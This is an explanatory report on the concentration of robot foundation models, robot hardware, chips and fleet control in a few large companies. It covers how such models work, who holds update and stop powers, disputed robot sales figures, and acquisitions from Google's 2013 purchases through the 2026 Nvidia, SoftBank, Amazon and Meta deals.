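# Concentration of AI and robotics in a few large companies: causes, risks and controls

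## What general-purpose robots are and what it means for their control to be concentrated

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical jobs without an engineer writing a new program for each. It can be a humanoid, an arm on a bench or a cart on wheels, because its generality comes from its software. Researchers class such machines as embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a survey of the field's risks, describe embodied AI as an evolution of ordinary robotics and acknowledge that the term is partly marketing.

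The same companies, or companies with the same owners, increasingly build both advanced AI and robots. In early December 2026 Tesla, which makes cars and the Optimus humanoid robot, was negotiating a merger with the rocket and AI company SpaceX. If such combinations continue, a few owners could direct a large number of machines that can lift, carry and build things, and can injure people.

### From camera image to motor command

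Most robots at work today are factory arms. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, follows the international standards body ISO in defining such a robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (IFR, 2026). A person does the reprogramming. To have an arm move cups from a conveyor to a tray, a technician guides it through a series of positions, the controller stores the joint angles, and the arm then repeats the movements. If a cup arrives five centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. Many factories add a camera to deal with this, but the camera usually locates one known part and passes its coordinates to a program that otherwise stays the same.

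A robot foundation model replaces that program. It is a large trained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, for many tasks and often for many robot bodies. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model, which, according to Perlo and colleagues, treats robot control as next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of data, such as a piece of a word, and a chatbot works by computing which token probably comes next.

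Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. Cameras on its head and wrists take pictures, and software divides each picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It converts the words of the instruction in a similar way. The patches and words then enter a neural network together, often with the current angles of the robot's joints. Developers have already trained this network on images, text and recordings of robots doing tasks, many of them under a person's remote control. The network computes the movement most likely to follow, given the scene and the instruction.

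In some designs the movement also comes out as tokens. Engineers might let the hand travel up to 5 cm forward or back per command and divide that 10 cm range into 256 steps of about 0.4 mm. Step 192, counted from the rear, then means "forward 2.5 cm". Other designs produce a short sequence of continuous positions. Either way, a conventional controller works out the joint angles, sends current to the motors and corrects errors hundreds of times a second. Then the cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again, so the next movement changes if someone slides the cup along the counter.

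General-purpose robots are economically attractive because the same network can process instructions about cups or plates without anyone writing a rule for each. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that an improvement to a traditional automation system mostly stayed where engineers had made it, whereas developers could reuse a better model across many sites and machines. Liu describes this as a potential, since these systems remain largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. The industry body IFR similarly reports in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance.

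This flexibility makes general-purpose robots less predictable. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, and they warn that a model may misidentify an object and then generate a plausible but unsafe plan. When a conventional arm goes wrong, a technician can usually find the faulty position or line of code, but a trained network has no such line to correct.

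### The four layers

A working robot service needs four things, here called layers: chips and computing, the model, the body with its components, and fleet operation.

A general-purpose robot needs computing power both in the data centre where developers train its model and in the smaller computer inside the robot. Nvidia sells chips for both, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data-centre capacity. The model comes from an AI laboratory, a specialised start-up or the robot maker. Perlo and colleagues name Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1 as important releases, and the start-up Physical Intelligence as a source of open tools.

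Robot bodies come from manufacturers such as AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH in China and Tesla in the United States, which depend on makers of motors, gears, sensors and batteries. IFR's *Humanoid Robots*, a position paper on national strategies, says a scalable supply chain for these components is a key element of China's approach. Fleet operation, the least visible layer, consists of the software and staff that assign tasks, watch for faults, install updates and send out repair crews. The operator may be the robot's maker, a rental company, a systems integrator (a firm that fits robots into a customer's site) or the customer.

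Liu uses a slightly longer list, with integration and deployment as separate items, and concludes from it that control can concentrate in the upstream layers, computing and models, while the downstream layers stay fragmented. For example, a thousand warehouses might each run their own robots but all depend on one model supplier. Liu bases this on work by the OECD and Britain's competition authority on AI infrastructure and foundation models in general, so applying it to robots is an inference from related markets, though a reasonable one.

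Some companies already work in several layers. Nvidia supplies both chips and a robot model. AgiBot builds robot bodies and, according to The Robot Report, has a framework for updating vision-language-action models online across whole fleets, so it also works on models and fleet operation.

### Three meanings of concentration

Concentration can mean that a few companies hold most of one layer, that one company holds several layers, or that one person controls the votes in the company that owns the robots. People often treat these as the same problem, but a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

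For shares of a single layer economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms give 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their shares alone would. It also makes the effect of a merger easy to calculate, because combining firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the example merge, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

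A company that owns several successive layers is vertically integrated, and the HHI does not measure this. If four companies each hold a quarter of every layer, from chips to fleets, the index is 2,500 in each layer. It is also 2,500 in each layer if sixteen separate companies, four to a layer, each hold a quarter of their layer. But in the first case, a newcomer with a good robot body may have to buy its chips and its model from direct competitors.

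Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes. A person's share of the votes can be much larger than their share of the company. A founder with 20 of a company's 100 shares has 71 per cent of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one (200 votes out of 280). One person may also control two companies that statisticians list separately. If the same founder controlled the firms with 40 and 30 per cent in the example above, the usual calculation would still give 3,000, but combining the firms under their controlling person would give 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400.

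### Who owns a robot and who controls it

A robot's legal owner has the right to sell it and records it on their balance sheet, but does not necessarily control what it does. Control depends on who can command the robot, update it, read its data and switch it off, and these may be different parties.

| Power | How someone uses it | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Assigns tasks, or steers the robot remotely | Staff on site, the fleet operator, the maker's remote staff |
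| Update | Installs new model weights or control software over a network | The model supplier, the robot maker, the fleet operator |
| Read data | Collects camera images, maps and activity logs | The fleet operator, the model supplier, sometimes the customer |
| Switch off | Presses the stop button, sends a remote stop, or closes the account the robot runs on | Anyone beside it, the fleet operator, the model supplier |

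A warehouse might rent forty humanoid robots from a service company that runs the fleet, while a bank finances and owns the robots and an AI company supplies their model from its cloud. Although the bank owns the robots, it cannot operate them, and the AI company could stop the whole fleet.

Such splits are becoming more common as renting spreads. IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* reported that a growing number of companies rented or subscribed to robots instead of buying them in 2024. The federation's release on 2025 reported that outright sale was still the main channel for transport and logistics robots, but that robots-as-a-service, in which the customer pays for use, had become the dominant model in the United States.

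The power to update software is the broadest of these powers, because new software can change how a robot responds to commands, what data it sends out and whether a remote stop still works. An update can't disable a stop button that cuts the motor current directly, but only a person standing next to the robot can press it. The supplier's control after the sale therefore depends largely on engineering choices that a buyer may never look at. The supplier has little control if the model runs on the robot's own computer and the buyer can refuse updates. But if the model runs in the supplier's data centre, or the robot accepts only software digitally signed by the supplier, the supplier keeps some control for as long as the robot is in use.

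The owner can also lose control over who reads the robot's data. Perlo and colleagues note that robots can monitor people's behaviour and contribute to the training of future models without those people's informed consent. They also cite research in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts, so outsiders with no contract may be able to read the data.

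### How many robots there are

General-purpose robots are still few. About 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional service use in 2025, compared with about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (The Business Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on then-unpublished IFR figures.

The federation's releases from later that September confirm the first number and update the second. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, and had 5 million in operation. Humanoid sales were thus equal to a little over 1 per cent of new industrial robot installations. Suppliers also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

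Other counts of humanoids for the same year run from nearly twice to nearly three times the federation's figure. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint put installations at 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC put shipments at about 18,000 (Jiemian, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*). Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* gives the highest figure, more than 20,000 robots produced.

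Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. The federation's 7,000 includes only full-size machines (above 140 cm) for commercial and professional uses "beyond R&D and entertainment", and excludes consumer and military robots. IDC includes entertainment and research, and CGTN (2026), reporting on IDC's figures, lists entertainment and commercial performances as the largest use. Height alone makes a large difference, since only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that IDC credits to AgiBot, the market leader on its count, were full-size.

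The organizations that publish these figures also count robots at different stages, and a robot produced in December may not reach its buyer until March. In its *Humanoid Robot Survey*, IFR asks suppliers for installations, meaning the start of productive work at the customer's site, and accepts shipments only where a supplier cannot report installations. According to its invitation to all humanoid suppliers, the federation began collecting this data only recently. It does not scale its service-robot sample up to the whole industry, so its figures leave out makers that did not reply. Some of the higher figures may be overstated, as All About Industries' *Humanoid robots* (2026) reports experts' warnings that certain totals may include orders for later years. Sources disagree even about a single company's output, with Omdia putting Unitree's shipments at 4,200 and Unitree claiming more than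 5,500.

The 7,000 figure is also partly inconsistent with the federation's other statements. Susanne Bieller, its secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were doing no productive work and had gone to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. This is hard to reconcile with "beyond R&D". Perhaps the phrase describes what suppliers built the robots for, while Bieller was describing who bought them. The survey form also specifies autonomous operation without remote control, although the federation acknowledges in its release that teleoperation is often necessary.

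Interact Analysis found that only about 10 per cent of the humanoid robots produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000, were in real-world applications. Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) describes these applications as mainly small proof-of-concept projects. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, according to Bieller.

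Bank of America's analysts, whom Reuters cites, expect far more humanoid shipments, with 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2030 figure would exceed the 806,000 industrial robots that the federation forecasts for 2029. But the federation also lists as obstacles safety standards, high costs and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry. One year of rapid growth from a tiny base is weak evidence that these obstacles will be overcome so soon.

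The number of humanoids is only a rough proxy for the number of general-purpose robots, because a humanoid can dance from a fixed script and a foundation model can control an ordinary robot arm. Liu notes that standard industrial-robot statistics do not identify which machines use reusable general models, and expects that such models may spread to existing robots. It is uncertain how far they could spread without new hardware, since many older arms lack the cameras and computers they would need. Where a retrofit is possible, a model supplier could gain control over robots that other companies built and sold years earlier.

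## How robotics and AI companies have come under common owners since 2013

In 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies in about six months, and in January 2014 it added DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. By mid-2017 it was selling the best known of the eight, Boston Dynamics, to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which later sold a controlling stake in the company to the carmaker Hyundai. In 2025 and 2026, SoftBank, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the chip maker Qualcomm bought or agreed to buy robotics businesses, and SpaceX and Tesla began negotiating a merger.

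### Google's purchases of 2013

According to *Stifled ambitions* (2017), Frank Tobe's retrospective for Robohub, the New York Times reporter John Markoff broke the news of Google's first seven purchases of robotics companies on 4 December 2013 and of the eighth, Boston Dynamics, ten days later. Google put the group under Andy Rubin, who had previously run Android, its phone operating system. Rubin told Markoff that he would begin with logistics and with work that people still did by hand, such as electronics assembly. He expected Google's robots eventually to automate any step between the supply chain and the customer's front door.

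The eight firms, which Chris Chesher described for The Conversation soon after the purchases, had little in common. Schaft, a spin-off from the University of Tokyo, built humanoid robots and had just won a rescue-robot contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with 27 points out of 32. Industrial Perception made 3D vision systems for unloading trucks. Redwood Robotics was developing a cheap arm, Meka made agile robots, and Holomni designed powered caster wheels. Bot & Dolly built the robotic camera rigs for the film *Gravity*, and its sister company Autofuss, a design studio, made promotional videos. Boston Dynamics, which the former MIT professor Marc Raibert founded in 1992, had more than 80 staff and had spent two decades developing walking machines, mostly for DARPA and the Pentagon.

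Google had bought companies working on robot bodies, components and machine vision. DeepMind worked on learning software, where Google was already strong. Outsiders could not tell whether Google meant to combine DeepMind's work with the robots, and this uncertainty caused much of the alarm that followed.

In a Guardian column that TechCity republished as *Google's Drive into Robotics Should Concern Us All*, John Naughton was more concerned about Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, than about the company assembling an army of droids, which he thought implausible. Google's share structure let the founders disregard other investors' opinions, and search advertising gave them the money to try almost anything. Naughton argued that Google would become one of the most powerful corporations on Earth if even a fraction of their projects succeeded.

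The robotics researcher AJung Moon (2014), in *What does it mean to have giants like Google, Apple and Amazon*, was pleased at first because she expected large investors to create jobs for roboticists and compete with one another. She became uneasy when Google bought Boston Dynamics, which did military work, and found Google's plan even more mysterious after it bought DeepMind. Moon considered talk of human extinction by Google's robots unhelpful. She thought the public was worried because no bodies existed to check that companies developed robots for desirable purposes, but she welcomed Google's plan for an ethics board.

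Chesher's doubts were more practical. Google would have to fit small university spin-offs into a large corporation, and he recalled Xerox PARC, a laboratory famous for its inventions and its failure to turn them into products. He also wondered what would happen to a young industry once Google had bought its best companies. Brian Gerkey, whom Tobe quotes, was optimistic and predicted that other investors would follow Google's example.

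### Why Google sold

Naughton's fear depended on Google's robotics effort succeeding, and it did not. Rubin left in 2014, and the group then changed its name and managers repeatedly. Robohub reports that James Kuffner, who led it for a time, moved to the Toyota Research Institute in January 2016, and that others left complaining of a lack of direction. Google discussed commercial projects but finished none. According to IEEE Spectrum's *SoftBank Acquires Boston Dynamics and Schaft*, outsiders saw little happen after the purchases.

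Google never merged Boston Dynamics into Replicant, the division that took in its other robotics firms, according to 9to5Google. Vision Systems Design's *Alphabet agrees to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank* mentions, but does not confirm, reports of open tension between the two sides in meetings. PYMNTS's *Softbank Buys Robotics Company Boston Dynamics From Google* notes that Boston Dynamics stopped pursuing DARPA contracts under Google's ownership. These contracts had been its main business, and it had no commercial product to replace them. By March 2016, Google's new parent company, Alphabet, was rumoured to want to sell Boston Dynamics because it would have nothing marketable ready for several years.

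Many engineers nevertheless had a financial reason to stay. Google's stock options typically vested over four years, so people who had joined in late 2013 would lose money if they left before late 2017. Mark Bergen and Joshua Brustein of Bloomberg Businessweek, whom Tobe quotes, wrote that many of the field's brightest minds had spent those years in a time capsule. None of the acquired companies had robots in use outside Alphabet's own offices, and Bergen and Brustein concluded that Google had held robotics back more than it had advanced it. This is hard to prove, since nobody knows what the engineers would have built elsewhere. Tobe notes that investment in robotics grew rapidly from 2015 to 2017, as Gerkey had predicted, though Google's example may not have been the cause.

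SoftBank announced in June 2017 that it would buy both Boston Dynamics and Schaft for undisclosed sums. Reuters' *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017) reports that, according to former Boston Dynamics employees, the team had struggled to find its place after Rubin's departure. Arnis Mangolds, a robotics expert who had worked with the company, said its technology was not ready for general use and that few owners would tolerate this.

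Google sold its best-known walking machines but kept DeepMind and its research on how robots learn. A smaller team ran what Tobe calls an "arm farm", a room of robot arms that learned by trial and error to grasp objects and shared what they learned. The team also trained simulated robots in the cloud and transferred the results to real ones.

### Boston Dynamics under SoftBank and Hyundai

SoftBank bought Aldebaran, a maker of humanoid robots, in 2012 and unveiled the humanoid Pepper in 2014. It stopped making Pepper in 2020 and agreed that year to sell most of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai. The sale closed in June 2021. In their joint announcement, the companies described the sale as the start of a "robotics value chain" running from components to logistics services (SoftBank, 2021), so Hyundai was planning vertical integration.

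Hyundai paid around 1 trillion won for 80 per cent of Boston Dynamics, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). The deal valued the whole company at $1.1 billion, so the 80 per cent was worth $880 million. The newspaper gives a lower figure of $674 million, probably because it converts the won at the 2026 exchange rate.

SoftBank kept the other fifth, with a put option that let it make Hyundai buy the shares later if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange. SoftBank did not match the capital Hyundai put in over the next five years, so its share fell to 9.65 per cent. It used the option in July 2026, days before it expired. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026) reports from a regulatory filing that the transfer was complete by the end of September. Hyundai's affiliates and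 its executive chair, Chung Euisun, now own all of Boston Dynamics. Chung personally held 22.5 per cent before this transfer.

The sale of SoftBank's last stake in Boston Dynamics suggests how uncertain the value of such companies is. *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a price that implies a value of about $3.4 billion for the whole company. The Korea Times estimated the stake at about 500 billion won, which implies about 5.2 trillion won for the company, but it also cites securities firms that value Boston Dynamics at up to 100 trillion won, nineteen times as much. The parties may have fixed the price of SoftBank's option to sell years earlier, so it isn't a reliable measure of market value. Still, SoftBank could have let the option lapse and kept the shares. The Korea Times reports the market's view that SoftBank would probably have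 kept them if a stock-market listing had been close.

Boston Dynamics remains far from profitable. In the first nine months of 2026 it lost 626.6 billion won, more than four times its revenue of 136 billion. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor steps up physical AI push amid Chinese competition, stock slump* (2026) reports cumulative losses of around 1.7 trillion won over five years. Hyundai's share price more than doubled after Boston Dynamics showed its Atlas humanoid in January 2026, but by October it had lost almost all of that gain, partly because investors were unsure when the robots would make money.

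Unlike Google, Hyundai has a use for the robots in its own factories. It plans to be able to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, more than four times the number of humanoids that the industry federation IFR counted worldwide in 2025. The first are due to sort parts at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly from 2030. A carmaker can test a robot in its own factory and absorb some of the early failures, whereas an independent robot maker has to find a customer willing to do so. Hyundai has yet to show that the robots work on the production line.

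Boston Dynamics may get the AI model for its Atlas humanoid from Google, its former owner. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to combine the Gemini Robotics models with the new Atlas, starting with tasks in the car industry (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Google had brought DeepMind and Boston Dynamics under common ownership twelve years earlier, but by the time of the partnership they had separate owners. Boston Dynamics had decided to build a commercial humanoid only in 2024, once advances in AI had made robots quicker to train.

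Neither Boston Dynamics nor Google bought shares in the other as part of the announcement. Their researchers were to work on the models at both companies. Boston Dynamics did not say who would own the data that Atlas collects or who would decide when to install a new version of the model. The announcement therefore does not show how much control Google would have over the robots.

### SoftBank's return to robotics

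SoftBank sold its last shares in Boston Dynamics while it was buying into many other robotics companies. In 2025 it set up a holding company, Robo HD, and moved about 20 robotics investments into it, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Weighs Deal for Robotics Startup Gravis* (2026). These include Berkshire Grey, which automates warehouses, the German robot maker Agile Robots, and Skild AI, which develops robot foundation models. SoftBank also planned to create Roze, an AI and robotics company, and list it in the United States. In July 2026 it was considering making Gravis, a Swiss firm that automates excavators, part of Roze.

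SoftBank's largest robotics deal by far is its October 2025 agreement to buy the robot division of the Swiss engineering group ABB for $5.375 billion. ABB makes conventional industrial arms, so SoftBank would gain factories, a service network and customers who already use ABB robots, which start-ups such as Skild AI cannot offer. The deal was still incomplete in early December 2026, after China had prohibited the transfer of ABB Robotics' Chinese business.

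SoftBank also renewed its connection with Marc Raibert by buying what is now the Robotics and AI Institute from Hyundai. The Robot Report wrote in 2022 that Hyundai and Boston Dynamics were investing more than $400 million in the institute, under Raibert's leadership, to work on the intelligence, agility and hardware of future robots. Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), a machine-written summary of The Robot Report's coverage, reports that SoftBank had completed the purchase by late November for an undisclosed price. An earlier summary on the same site cites several sources who said that the original funding had run out. If so, Hyundai sold the institute when its long-term research needed new funding, but kept Boston Dynamics, which makes the robots.

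Le Fil Robotique says the institute's work on learning and simulation could plausibly help Skild AI or Agile Robots, though SoftBank has announced no such plan. Both companies have other shareholders and their own managers, so SoftBank can't simply order them to share data or adopt the same model.

### Chips, open software and the big platforms

Nvidia and Qualcomm have been buying the places where developers get their software. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

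Most of the price in Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face is for the website, but the deal also includes what The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* calls a "budding robot business". Hugging Face owns the French robot maker Pollen Robotics and maintains LeRobot, an open library of robot-learning software. Nvidia already sells chips for robots and publishes its own robot model. The purchase would also give it the site where many small developers download rival models or the recordings to train one. Even if Nvidia keeps every promise of openness, it could see early which robot models are becoming popular.

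Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued his company at $7 billion. A year later, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Delangue approached Nvidia. Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

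In September 2026, Qualcomm agreed to buy PickNik, a Colorado company that maintains MoveIt, for an undisclosed sum. MoveIt is free software for planning how a robot arm should move, for example to reach a cup without hitting the shelf above it. Boursorama reports that developers use it in almost every sector, and that Qualcomm will keep it open source while making it easier to use with Dragonwing, its own robot computing platform. Le Fil Robotique's *Qualcomm va racheter PickNik Robotics et maintenir MoveIt en open source* (2026) adds that members of PickNik's team began MoveIt at the robotics laboratory Willow Garage. Competitors can copy the code and develop it without Qualcomm, but Qualcomm will employ the engineers who know it best and set their priorities.

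Amazon has the longest successful record of these buyers. In 2012 it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, which became the basis of its warehouse-robot division, according to HotNews.ro's *Amazon a cumpărat o companie ce produce roboți „prietenoși”*. Amazon now has more than 1 million robots in its warehouses. In March 2026 it bought two more firms within about a week. One was the Swiss company Rivr, which makes machines for doorstep delivery, and the other was Fauna Robotics, which makes Sprout, a small humanoid that costs $50,000. AP's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026) notes that Sprout can dance and pick up a teddy bear but can't lift anything heavy. Sprout's buyers were mainly research laboratories.

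Amazon has done much worse with home robots. Its wheeled robot Astro, launched in 2021, reached only a few thousand households. In 2024 Amazon abandoned its purchase of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot after regulators in Europe and the United States raised obstacles, and it owed a $94 million break-up fee. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a robotics newsletter, reports that Amazon has now put Fauna in a Personal Robotics Group with much of the Astro team and staff from Lab126, the laboratory that developed the Kindle and Echo.

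Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said in 2025 that the company aimed to license robot software to other companies, as Google does with Android, according to Engadget's *Meta acquires robotics AI startup as it makes the push into humanoid*. In May 2026, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a start-up working on the control of humanoids, for an undisclosed price. The start-up's staff joined Meta's main AI laboratory, according to Mint's *Meta buys humanoid robot startup Assured Robot Intelligence as 8,000 job cuts*. One of its founders, Lerrel Pinto, had also co-founded Fauna, so two of the largest technology companies bought start-ups he co-founded within about two months of each other. Meta has also built a humanoid prototype with the Chinese company Fourier and is working on a second version, according to people familiar with the project cited in The Information's *Meta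 Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*.

The main deals, with their status in early December 2026, are as follows.

| Date | Buyer | Target | Price | Layer gained | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Amazon | Kiva Systems | $775 million | Bodies, fleet operation | Kept; basis of Amazon's warehouse robots |
| 2013 | Google | Eight firms, including Boston Dynamics and Schaft | Not disclosed | Bodies, components, vision | Programme ended without a product; Boston Dynamics sold |
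| January 2014 | Google | DeepMind | Not disclosed | Models | Kept; now supplies robot models |
| June 2017 | SoftBank | Boston Dynamics | Not disclosed | Bodies | Control sold to Hyundai in 2021 |
| June 2021 | Hyundai | 80% of Boston Dynamics | About 1 trillion won | Bodies | Kept |
| July–September 2026 | Hyundai affiliates and chair | Last 9.65% of Boston Dynamics | About $325 million | No new layer | Complete; 100% owned |
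| October 2025 | SoftBank | ABB Robotics | $5.375 billion | Bodies, factories, service | Agreed; China prohibited part |
| March 2026 | Amazon | Fauna Robotics | Not disclosed | Bodies | Complete |
| May 2026 | Meta | Assured Robot Intelligence | Not disclosed | Models | Complete |
| September 2026 | Nvidia | Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | Distribution of models, some bodies | Agreed, subject to approval |
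| September 2026 | Qualcomm | PickNik | Not disclosed | Control software | Agreed, subject to closing conditions |
| November 2026 | SoftBank | Robotics and AI Institute | Not disclosed | Research for models and bodies | Reported complete |

### What the buyer gets from each form of deal

A company's buyer gets everything it owned, including its patents, its recordings of robots at work and any factories. If the company can send software to robots it has already sold, the buyer gets that power too. SoftBank would gain far more of this power from ABB, which has many industrial customers, than Amazon gained from Fauna, which had launched its first robot only two months before the purchase. Staff are the part of a purchase that the buyer is most likely to lose. Google owned the patents and prototypes of the eight companies it bought, but it could not stop people like Kuffner from leaving.

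A minority stake brings a share of the profits and perhaps a seat on the board, but usually no right to read the company's data or install software on its robots. SoftBank's 9.65 per cent stake in Boston Dynamics, for example, came with a valuable right to sell the stake but no control over the company's Atlas robots. A minority stake matters more when it is a step towards a takeover. Bloomberg reports that SoftBank might increase its stake in Gravis in stages, by buying existing shares and investing new capital.

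In a hire-and-licence deal, one company hires a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Amazon did this in 2024 with Covariant, a Californian developer of robot foundation models, hiring its founders and taking a non-exclusive licence to its models. The hiring company does not get factories, and the start-up keeps its existing customer contracts. But a small company that has lost its founders may find it hard to improve its model, and its customers could end up with robots that nobody is developing further.

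A company that supplies AI for robots can gain influence over them without owning any part of their maker. How much influence Google gains over Atlas through its supply partnership depends on where DeepMind's model runs and whether Hyundai can refuse updates, but companies rarely publish such terms.

Full purchases and supply partnerships matter most for robots already in use, because either can give the buyer or partner the right to update those robots. Hiring and minority stakes mostly affect which robots companies will build next.

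### Accumulation and resale

Many of the companies bought in the table's older deals were later resold. Google failed to build a business from its eight companies, SoftBank stopped making Pepper and sold Boston Dynamics, and Hyundai sold the research institute it had founded four years earlier. Large companies have repeatedly overestimated how soon robots would earn money, then lost patience or seen the staff leave.

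Resale did not spread ownership more widely. Boston Dynamics went from Alphabet to SoftBank to Hyundai without becoming independent again. Each buyer was a very large group, presumably because few others could pay for years of losses. Hyundai has since bought out the last outside shareholder. People in the industry expect a stock market listing around 2029 or 2030, which would bring in new shareholders, but Hyundai could sell a minority stake and keep control.

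In the purchases that lasted, the buyer had its own use for what it bought. Amazon put Kiva's robots to work in its warehouses, and Hyundai intends to do the same with Atlas in its car plants. Google kept DeepMind, whose research was useful to it whether or not any robots sold. Google's robots and SoftBank's Pepper needed outside customers, and there were too few. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that manufacturers and logistics companies are more likely than investors to keep the robot makers they buy.

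Amazon's case also shows that counting acquisitions can miss the most important kind of accumulation, which is growth inside one owner. Its million robots came mainly from a single purchase, after which it spent more than a decade building and deploying machines itself. No other buyer in the table has a robot fleet of comparable size, though some have bought more companies.

It is too early to classify the deals of 2025 and 2026. Three of the largest or most strategic, those for ABB Robotics, Hugging Face and PickNik, had been agreed but not completed when the parties last reported on them, and Google's programme also looked formidable in its first year. The main difference this time is that buyers in 2013 had no general model that could run on many kinds of robot, so eight companies with different machines remained eight separate projects. A buyer with a robot foundation model can at least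 try to use it across different machines, which gives it a stronger reason to keep the companies it buys.

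## Why robots, data and AI models tend to gather in a few companies

A company that owns both an AI model that controls robots and many robots could have advantages over smaller rivals. The model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, working robots may supply data that improve it, and chips and factories cost more than most firms can raise. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of these advantages on a small scale. But cheap robots and openly released models help newcomers, and shipments of humanoids became less concentrated during 2026.

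### The cost of the first copy

A company that trains a robot model pays most of the cost before the first customer uses it. If development costs F and each robot adds a running cost c, the average cost across n robots is:

F/n + c

Suppose developing an AI model for robots costs $50 million, and computing and support cost $1,000 per robot. A company with 1,000 robots pays an average of $51,000 for each, while a company with 100,000 pays $1,500. The larger company can charge less even if the two companies' models are equally good.

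*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes this mechanism in AI generally. Developers have to pay for processors, data centres, electricity, engineers and repeated experiments, which favours firms that can finance projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better models then attract customers, whose payments finance the next round of infrastructure.

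In robotics, data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Chatbot developers found most of their text on the internet, but robot developers need someone to record physical movements, such as a hand closing around a cup. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained its robot model on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements. If one person records for 2,000 hours a year, that would take 50 people a full year, not counting equipment and failed attempts. A well-funded start-up could pay for this, but few universities could. Computing was also a limit for Xiaomi, which used only about 20,000 hours in its tests of how performance grows with data, to stay within its computing budget.

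A large initial investment can also make later tasks easier to teach. Xiaomi gave its finished model 36 hours of recordings covering four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, and the model succeeded in 75 per cent of trials. π0.5, a model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, reached 40 per cent with the same amount of data. Xiaomi ran this comparison itself, with only ten trials per task for each model.

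### The data loop and where it can break

Robots that do paid work could produce training data as a by-product. Imagine a company that rents robots to shops. The robots record camera images and arm movements while they stock shelves, and send the recordings to a data centre. People or software mark which attempts succeeded, and engineers use the results to train a new version of the robots' AI model and install it on every robot. If the robots now drop fewer packages, more shops rent them, and the larger fleet records more data.

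Galbot, a Chinese company that makes humanoids for shops, wants to grow this way. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which covers figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reports that Galbot ties its model closely to how its shops run and improves the model with data from real transactions.

The loop from more robots to more data, better models and more customers can break at any step. A shop may refuse to let cameras send pictures of its customers to the supplier. Someone has to judge the robots' attempts and put fallen packages back, and if this work grows as fast as the fleet, the data are no longer a cheap by-product of running the robots. A thousand more recordings of the same shelf may teach the model little. Even a better model may not bring in more customers if they choose robots by price or repair service.

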